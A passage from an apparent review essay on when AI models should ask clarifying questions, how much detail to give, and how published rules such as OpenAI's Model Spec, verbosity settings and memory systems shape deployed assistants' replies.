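| "Hours?" | 0.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| "Are you open today?" | 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "What are your hours?" | 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If $p$ is the chance that the sender wants to go today, the value of asking in the fifth column is $3 \times \min(p,\, 1-p)$. This value is highest at even odds and falls to 0.15 when the museum is 95% sure, so an assistant that asked whenever it had any doubt would ask far too often. Asking is worth more when a wrong guess would do more harm. If the short reply sent the person choosing a day on a wasted two-hour journey, and that outcome had a value of −20, asking would be worth 2.4 in the second row instead of 0.6.

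The last column takes into account the two-part written reply, which serves both kinds of sender almost perfectly, so asking a question first adds little. Asking is therefore most useful when one answer can't serve everyone. Speech is one example, because people can't skim it. Actions are another, because an agent can't both delete a file and keep it.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, built the choice between guessing, giving several answers and asking into a training reward:

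$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times (\text{questions asked}) - \beta \times (\text{words in the final answer}).$$

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. One test question is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. If both readings are equally likely, a guess scores 50 on average, while asking or giving both figures could score 100 before deductions. If asking loses 20 points and the second figure adds eight words, the better choice depends on the deduction per word. At one point a word, the second figure loses 8 points, so giving both is better than asking. At five points a word, which might suit a spoken reply, it loses 40, so asking is better.

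Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with the two costs, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, as part of its input. The trained model adjusted to the costs, including values not used in training. Models that only had the costs explained in a prompt failed to adjust, even when they reasoned step by step. Somebody still has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each user, which Berant and colleagues leave for later work.

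### From search queries to simulated conversations

Much of the earlier research on clarifying questions came from search. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset built on topics from TREC's web search evaluations. Most of these topics are ambiguous or have several aspects, called facets. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) describes how crowd workers wrote clarifying questions for each topic, then answered them for each facet. The dataset covers 762 pairs of topic and facet, with an average of 3.85 facets per topic, according to *Guided Transformer* (2020). When an oracle chose the question with hindsight, asking one good question made the top search result relevant more than two and a half times as often. This is an upper limit, because a real system has to choose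 its question in advance.

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, examined 14,042 questions from a standard collection of Google queries and found that more than half were ambiguous. They set the task of finding every plausible answer and rewriting the question to match each one, which amounts to answering broadly. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposed asking the user instead, and paired each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question.

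Ordinary preference training may discourage assistants from asking questions. Raters usually judge a reply without seeing what would come after it, so a question looks less complete than a confident guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this was why models rarely asked, and changed how the comparisons were labelled. They simulated several users who had typed the same words but wanted different answers. Each user replied to the model's question, the model answered, and the label depended on how many users got the answer they wanted. If three users want three different answers, a good question may satisfy all of them, whereas a guess can satisfy only one. When a question and a direct answer satisfied the same number of users, the label favoured the direct answer.

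In tests on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, this labelling improved the match with the users' answers by 4% to 5% over standard labelling and made the models about 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. However, the tie rule is the only penalty for asking, so a question that helped one user in a hundred would still be rated above a direct answer, even though the other 99 would have used a turn on it without benefit.

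### Models that see ambiguity but rarely ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them labelled ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But the models nearly always answered when they were simply given the same questions. Anthropic's Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, at a rate of about 5%, and supplying relevant Wikipedia passages lowered the rate further.

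The first result is weaker evidence that the models recognize ambiguity than it seems, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. A low rate of asking is also not always a mistake. AmbigQA's labels show that a question has more than one reading but not how likely each reading is, and if nine in ten askers mean the same thing, a direct answer is usually best.

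Still, a rate of 5% or less is hard to defend when more than half the questions are ambiguous. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but many of the newer models tested in YapBench also wrote long replies to unclear messages when a brief request to clarify would have been enough.

### Rewards for when and how to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method with separate rewards for deciding whether to ask and for asking well. The first reward depends on whether people labelled the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

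The reward for *how* depends on what the user's reply reveals. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without that reply, and the reward is proportional to

$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without it}).$$

A reply that raises the probability from 10% to 60% gives $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. In one example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers two years. If the assistant asks "Could you provide more context?", the user restates the request and the assistant gives a wrong figure. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" leads to the right one.

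The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. The table shows the effect of removing each reward from a seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Rewards used | Accuracy | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
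| How only | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| When only | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The reward for when to ask mostly determines how often the model asks, and the reward for how to ask makes its questions more useful. But only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. At that rate, the model with both rewards asks about 14 useful questions and 22 needless ones per 100 requests, so six in ten of its questions go to people whose requests were already clear. Neither reward accounts for the extra turn a question adds, and the reward for when to ask treats a request with two equally likely readings the same as one with a much likelier reading.

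In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead value a question by its effect on the finished task. They run the agent several times with the question and several times without it, starting from the same point in a simulated conversation, and compare the average scores. Their example is a choice between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but couldn't affect the choice, whereas asking when they must arrive could settle it.

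An agent completed 35% of airline service tasks when estimates of task value guided its training. It completed 27% without such guidance and 23% when the guidance favoured questions that revealed the most about the user. Results varied by two or three points between training runs, so the benefit from using task value is clearer than the harm from favouring informative questions.

On IN3, a test with both vague and clear instructions, CLEAT asked on 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Huang and colleagues note that methods that ask about equally often can differ considerably in how well they judge when to ask. But IN3 is a poor test of that judgment. Its published scores fit a test set of 95 vague and only 13 clear instructions. With that mix, a program that always asked would be right 88% of the time, more often than CLEAT. The same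 figures imply that CLEAT asked needlessly on about 28% of the clear instructions.

CIGAsk needs people to label which requests are ambiguous. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid this by having five language models answer each request and grouping the answers by meaning. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls in group $i$, the disagreement is the entropy

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is zero if all five models agree and 0.50 (using natural logarithms) if one differs. The threshold for asking is 0.45, so one differing model would exceed it. Another model judges whether the request is complete, and a further model makes the decision when the two signals conflict. Yang and colleagues then train a single eight-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 examples labelled this way.

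The trained model correctly judged whether to ask on 82% of one test set and 65% of another. The best untrained model scored 62% on the second set. On IN3, the trained model scored 87%, again just below a program that always asks. Experts and ordinary users preferred its responses to those of most other models, though its advantage over the larger models was smaller.

Disagreement between models can also mean that a request has many good answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) puts clear questions with an unlimited range of answers in a separate category. Five models asked to name a cat will probably suggest five different names, and the owner may want that variety.

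### Questions that users can answer

A question has no value if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using bug reports from which they removed information such as error messages, steps to reproduce the bug and version numbers. In a sample of 700 altered reports, these omissions cut the share of bugs a coding agent could fix from 43.8% to 23.7%.

The researchers estimated how strongly each kind of information was associated with success. Error messages had the strongest association, followed by details of how to make the repair, though the margins of error overlapped. They conclude that the facts people leave out most often aren't the ones that matter most. But their text and table differ on which kind is missing from 65% of a set of vague reports. If the table is right, it is error messages, which would undermine that conclusion.

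The evidence on what users can supply is clearer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as an error log, and unanswerable ones about the program's internal workings. The researchers then trained CLARITI, an eight-billion-parameter module that asks questions before the agent starts work, and compared it with GPT-5 on 250 altered reports.

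| Source of questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without a reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Agent given the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 fixed about the same number of faults, differing by only three out of 250, but CLARITI asked two fewer questions per report. Of CLARITI's questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Without the reward for answerable questions, most of the benefit disappeared. Even in the full version, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had answers in the original report, so the simulated user couldn't answer many of them.

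### Users who can stop answering

In the training experiments above, the assistant's questions were answered by simulated users, who don't get bored as people do. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant on simulated users and then tested it on people. The assistant writes descriptions for an image generator. To train it, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the assistant for the share of missing details it recovered by asking.

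With patient simulated users and one question per missing detail, the assistant recovered 78% of the details after training, up from 28% before. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14%, about the same as before training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. Training on simulated users who might stop answering at any point brought no clear benefit. With such users, an assistant trained on them recovered 66% of the details, and one trained on patient users recovered 69%.

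The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. It had never practised stopping, because in training it always had to keep asking until it reached a fixed number of questions or the user gave up.

In the test on people, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone used both the trained and the untrained assistant.

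| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained assistant, people got closer matches with fewer answers and in less time, although they read and wrote more words. Users who mind turns more than words may find this less of a burden, but the study didn't measure how it felt to them. The gains in similarity are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so users might not notice them. The assistant asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped, so the test shows that it asked good questions but didn't measure whether it could tell when to ask one.

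Asking a question first in every conversation can easily add more turns than it saves. In the user study from *Is That Clear?*, asking first lowered the share of trials with follow-up requests by 14 percentage points, so asking every time prevented follow-ups in only about one conversation in seven.

### Hidden facts and hidden amounts

Most of these tests leave out a fact or make a meaning unclear, such as the year of a set of accounts, which basketball team someone means, or the colour of a car in a photograph. Few leave out how much detail the asker wants. The closest is a category Su and Cardie call "scope", which covers questions that could be answered at several levels of detail. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battlefield. People often gave scope as the reason a question was ambiguous, but nearly all the models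 cited it much less often. Models may therefore be worst at noticing the kind of ambiguity that matters most for judging how much detail an asker wants.

CLAIM's signal would probably miss it too. If five models all give 100 °C as the boiling point of water, CLAIM would not ask whether the asker is a child with a worksheet or a technician checking a thermometer.

A wrong guess about a hidden fact is also worse than one about a hidden amount, because the wrong year's figure is useless but a reader can skip an unneeded paragraph. In the earlier scoring scheme for the last train to Leeds, the best fixed reply has an average penalty of 1.3 if the traveller, the journalist and the poster checker don't say why they are asking. Learning the asker's purpose could reduce that to zero, so a question is worth at most 1.3 points, the penalty for 13 unneeded words. Most people would rather skim 13 words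 than answer a question and wait. The case for asking is stronger before a job that takes an hour, a long spoken explanation or a change to someone's files.

When a question is worthwhile, one about the asker's situation may be better than "How much detail would you like?" The traveller who doesn't know about the replacement bus would probably ask for very little detail. "Are you travelling tonight?" is easy to answer, and the clerk learns from the answer whether the bus matters. The software study is consistent with this, since its most useful questions were about things that users could observe, and the agent had to work out what followed from the answers.

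Some askers haven't yet decided what they want. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) study "soft" descriptions, such as calling an essay original, which allow several reasonable interpretations. People broadly agreed on which descriptions were softer, and they interpreted those in more varied ways. "A quick overview" is presumably soft in the same way. Holter and colleagues point out that people may discover what they mean only after seeing how someone applies their words, in which case a first draft may reveal more than a question would.

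A benchmark for scope could use the three people asking about the last train, hide their purposes from the assistant and deduct points for each clarifying question it asks. It would also need requests where one purpose is much more common than the others, so that an assistant that always asked would score badly.

### A short answer with an offer of more

An assistant can also give a short answer and offer to continue, so only people who want more need another turn. Suppose in the museum example that an extra turn subtracts 1 from what the asker gets and reading an offer subtracts 0.2. Someone who wants to go today then gets $10 - 0.2 = 9.8$, and someone choosing a day accepts the offer and gets $7 - 1 = 6$.

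| Reply | "Hours?" | "Are you open today?" |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Question first | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Short reply with an offer | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Two-part reply, on screen | 8.25 | 9.3 |
| Two-part reply, read aloud | 6.75 | 6.9 |

The offer works better than asking first with either message because people who want to go today don't need an extra turn. On a screen, the two-part reply works better than the offer, since nobody has to wait for the timetable. In speech, the offer works best, which supports OpenAI's preference for a brief spoken overview and an offer to continue.

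Such offers can become padding. With these numbers, an offer is worth including only if more than about 9% of askers need the timetable. That figure assumes that people choosing a day wouldn't write back unless prompted. If some would, the threshold is higher, because the offer gains them nothing. "Let me know if you'd like more information" adds nothing because everyone using a chat assistant already knows that they can write again. "We close early on some days. Shall I list them?" is more useful because it tells the asker something they may not have known.

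An offer is also a poor substitute for a fact that the asker needs. The clerk could say, "At 23:14. Would you like to hear about changes to tonight's service?" That offer takes ten words, as many as telling the traveller about the bus would. A traveller in a hurry might say no and not learn about the bus.

None of the studies above compares asking first with giving a short answer and offering more, and common ways of scoring replies would misjudge the second approach. YapBench would count every character of the offer as excess, and a rater who sees only one reply can't tell whether anyone would accept. Zhang and colleagues' simulated future turns could be adapted to score offers, subtracting a little for users who don't need the offer and adding for those who accept it and get what they were missing. In a deployed assistant, the simplest check would be to measure how often people accept.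 If only 2% of users accept an offer, it is probably wasting everyone else's time.

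## Written rules and settings in deployed assistants

Developers of deployed assistants have to decide, for millions of users at once, when the assistant should ask, when it should guess and how much it should say. Some publish their rules, as OpenAI has done since its first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's summary of that version lists asking clarifying questions when necessary, helping without overstepping, and being thorough but efficient.

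The rules below come from the version of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly on other subjects. The August revision removed outdated guidance for models that can't reason before replying, probably including a passage that let them work through a hard problem in the visible answer before stating the result.

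OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how closely they follow it.

### Rules and their rank

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override *root* rules. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. Instructions from the business that built the product rank third, followed by instructions from the user. The Spec's own *user-level* rules are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. Context, such as the user's tone or history, can also override its *guidelines*.

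| Subject | What OpenAI asks of the assistant | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a request | Consider the intent as well as the wording | Root |
| Actions | Stay within the agreed scope and limit side effects | Root |
| Unrequested changes | Leave alone whatever the user didn't ask to change | User |
| Withheld facts | Don't deliberately hold back anything that would materially change the user's understanding | User |
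| Fitting the occasion | Say more on complicated topics, less in chat and on simple facts | User |
| Length | Be thorough, but leave out redundant text | Guideline |
| Clarifying questions | Weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking | Guideline |
| Unrequested concerns | Briefly mention a likely conflict with the user's long-term goals | Guideline |

The rules about actions are much stricter than the rules about words. An agent must get approval before going beyond the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, but it needn't ask about steps the request logically requires. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users have to approve every trivial step, because they may get used to approving everything. Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction between words and actions in the constitution for Claude, as in the earlier example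 of the second bug.

### When rules conflict

OpenAI's length guideline lists considerations that conflict with each other. Informative detail, willingness to do tedious work, and finished products such as a complete email favour longer replies, while limits on output and the time and money wasted on redundant text favour shorter ones. The guideline settles the conflict only for requests that plainly need a long reply, which the assistant should generally carry out without objecting. For most other requests, the assistant has to weigh the considerations itself.

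OpenAI's rules on caveats are easier to reconcile. OpenAI discourages stock phrases such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", but wants the assistant to express uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. The second rule is close to van Rooij's idea that the value of an answer depends on the decision the asker is trying to make.

Some conflicts are between the business that deploys an assistant and the person using it, so how much the user gets can depend only partly on how much they want. In one example, a business has set up an algebra tutor that gives hints but no solutions, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI ranks the business above the user, so it wants the tutor to keep giving hints. A shop can also tell its assistant not to bring up competitors' products, even though a customer might want to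 hear about them.

Root rules can also delay an action the user has clearly requested. When a user asks the assistant to delete six months of old promotional email, OpenAI wants it to suggest archiving the messages instead and wait for a reply, because deletion is hard to undo.

OpenAI's guidance on clarifying questions consists mainly of examples. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, it should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it remembers that they support one of them. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two cases differ, but a likely reason is that Rochester, New York, is the more likely meaning, while a wrong guess about the Giants would give the user a long list of useless names.

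If a program will read the output, the assistant shouldn't ask clarifying questions. If a programmer asks it to translate some code into JavaScript and return only valid code, but doesn't say where the code will run, the assistant should guess. It can state its guess in a comment, since the output will still be valid code.

### Controls for users and programmers

Programmers who use OpenAI's models can set a maximum number of output tokens, and for GPT-5 models they can also set verbosity to low, medium or high. OpenAI says verbosity influences the level of detail but doesn't impose a limit. There is no setting for minimum length, so programmers who want one have to put it in the prompt. A *stop sequence* ends the reply when the model produces a certain piece of text. For example, if the sequence is "6.", a numbered list ends after five items.

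ChatGPT users can choose a style and tone, adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use, and save instructions for later conversations.

| Control | What it conveys | What it can't convey about one question |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | The most the model may write | Which facts must fit under the cap |
| Stop sequence | Where to stop | Whether the asker needs a sixth item |
| Verbosity setting | A general level of detail | Which details matter |
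| Requested length, such as 50 words | A target for this reply | Whether 50 words are enough |
| Style preset | A preferred manner | The purpose of the question |
| Saved instruction | A lasting preference or fact about the user | Whatever is different today |

A cap is the crudest of these controls because it can cut a reply off anywhere. The station clerk's reply might end at "At 23:14, but it's a", and the traveller would know that something was wrong but not what. OpenAI says in the Spec that it will tell the model about any cap the programmer has set. If the output won't fit, the model should deliver the first part and offer to continue, and OpenAI treats an abridged version as a violation. Its guide for programmers also suggests telling the model to say "Need more room" when a limit is too tight, so that the reader at least knows something is missing.

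A model on a low verbosity setting can still mention the replacement bus, but the setting doesn't indicate that the bus matters. The same setting applies to the child with a worksheet and the cook in La Paz, although the cook needs more than the child. The setting works best in a product where most requests are alike, such as an app that only looks up train times.

Saved instructions can convey more than the other settings because users write them in their own words. "Keep it short" asks for a length that will sometimes be wrong. If the user has written "I use a wheelchair and travel by train", the assistant has reason to mention a replacement bus and to leave out the steps at a museum the user isn't visiting. If a saved instruction has the same rank as a user message, a later request for detail overrides a saved request for brevity, because OpenAI gives priority to the later of two instructions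 at the same level.

### Whether agents remember how to help

Many people never open a settings page, so an assistant might instead learn from their reactions. In October 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with MemPABench, a benchmark that covers 14 interaction preferences, including how much the agent says, how much of its reasoning it shows, and whether it acts without asking.

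A language model simulated four users, whose preferences came mostly from transcripts of characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. The researchers changed names and places so that agents couldn't recognise the characters. In 99 sessions set over four months, each user reacted to what the agent did but never named the setting they wanted. Some preferences differed between work and private life, and five per user changed during the sessions. At the end, the agent had to choose the right setting for each preference in each context.

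The table shows averages over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In the last row, the researchers simply told the agent what the user preferred.

| Memory | Right setting | Right at work and in private, when they differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
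| Summary file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Three of the four memory systems were barely better than random choice, which would get 45.2% of the settings right, and no better than having no memory. These three search their stores for text that resembles the user's latest message, so a message about a meeting tends to bring back earlier meetings, but not the user's complaint that the agent explains too much. With these systems, an applicable preference reached the agent in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, compared with 60 of 111 with the summary file.

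The summary file caused a different problem. One user asked the agent in a private session to handle one task at a time. The agent then did the same at work, where the user wanted it to organise several tasks together. An agent that carried over "be brief" in the same way could leave out needed detail.

The row for agents that were told the preference is the closest to a saved instruction. These agents found it easier to choose the right setting than to follow it. For five settings, including terse replies, hidden reasoning and few alternatives, they chose correctly 96% of the time, but a model judge found that only 59% of their replies followed the user's preference well. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section giving three reasons for its choice of day. The agents usually said too much under the three settings that call for saying less, and usually asked too little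 under the two that concern asking for information.

Four fictional people are a small sample, and the model that played them also scored the replies. A second model re-judged some of the replies, and its judgments supported the scores. However, real users may state their preferences more plainly than the benchmark's rules allowed.

### Changes to released models

OpenAI has adjusted the length and style of ChatGPT's replies several times since early 2025.

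| Date | Model | Change | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | Slightly more concise, with simpler formatting | Early testers' impressions |
| June 2025 | o4-mini | Withdrew a version meant to improve reply length | Monitoring tools flagged more content |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More often puts the most important information first | Better style and quality |
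| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats | User feedback |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" | Better tone in follow-ups |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies | Easier to read and more natural |

Most of these changes remove excess, though OpenAI also promised richer answers from web searches in the 3 March update. The change to teasers fits the earlier calculation about offers, in which every reader loses a little time and only some gain. OpenAI doesn't give reply lengths from before or after these updates or report whether users preferred the new versions, so the notes don't establish whether the changes worked.

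The withdrawn version of o4-mini had been out for less than a week. It may be an example of what Lamparth and colleagues found experimentally, that a penalty on length disturbed other traits. But OpenAI didn't say whether the new version wrote more or less than the old one, or why the number of flags rose.

A setting can also change without the user touching it. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" level too, so people who had chosen that level got less thinking than before for over three weeks, until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

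### Unrequested warnings and considerations

The case for volunteering information is that people can't ask about a danger they don't know exists. Suppose a warning costs $c$ to a reader who doesn't need it, and leaving it out costs $L$ to one who does. If $p$ is the chance that the asker needs the warning, it is worth including when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}.$$

In the earlier example of the station replies, the penalty was 1 for a ten-word warning and 10 for leaving out the bus, so the clerk should mention the bus if more than about 9% of askers need to know. If the penalty for an omission could be 1,000, as with a dangerous mixture of medicines, the threshold drops to 0.1%.

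With a threshold that low, fifty risks might each qualify for a warning, and together the warnings would take up 500 words. A reader might give up before reaching the one that applies. The assistant therefore has to judge the list as a whole and put the most likely and most serious risks first.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) extends the case from facts to ways of thinking about a decision. Its author wrote several scenarios, drafted the advice an assistant should ideally give, and compared it with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In high-stakes scenarios, the assistants often went straight into detailed analysis, but the author wanted them to ask whether the person should be deciding so quickly or alone.

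In one scenario, a senator's aide asks which two or three health bills to prioritise. The senator cares about passing laws and about how voters at home will react to them. A bill on pandemic preparedness does badly on both counts. Forethought wants the assistant to answer the question first, then raise that bill separately and say openly that it doesn't fit the aide's criteria.

Telling a traveller about a bus serves the traveller's own purpose, but the pandemic bill mainly serves the public, so mentioning it is excess unless the aide or the senator would want to know. OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, although it lets the assistant assume that users have a weak preference for the general good. Forethought wants the bar for raising a new consideration to depend on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be. If a person with integrity would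 feel obliged to mention something, the assistant should probably raise it, but it should hold back if the user is likely to find the remark preachy or irrelevant. Forethought's sample reply gives the bill a short paragraph and then returns to the aide's question.

Forethought's author, who spent only a couple of days on the exercise, also raises many of the objections to this approach. Unrequested considerations can seem preachy or manipulative, and an assistant trained to raise them in important decisions might start raising them everywhere. They can also make replies very long. Forethought's ideal reply to a chief executive who is considering a pause in AI development has five parts, ending with a question about how the executive is coping. No users rated these replies, so we don't know whether people facing such decisions would find them useful.

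OpenAI's examples show how hard it is to decide when an assistant should add something the user didn't ask for. OpenAI considers it condescending to tell someone whose favourite state is Massachusetts that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth. But when a user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter, OpenAI wants the assistant to hold off drafting it and point out that quitting could delay the user's plan to buy a home. The stakes justify mentioning the house but not withholding the letter, because a draft does no harm until the user sends it. The assistant could put one sentence about the house above the letter.
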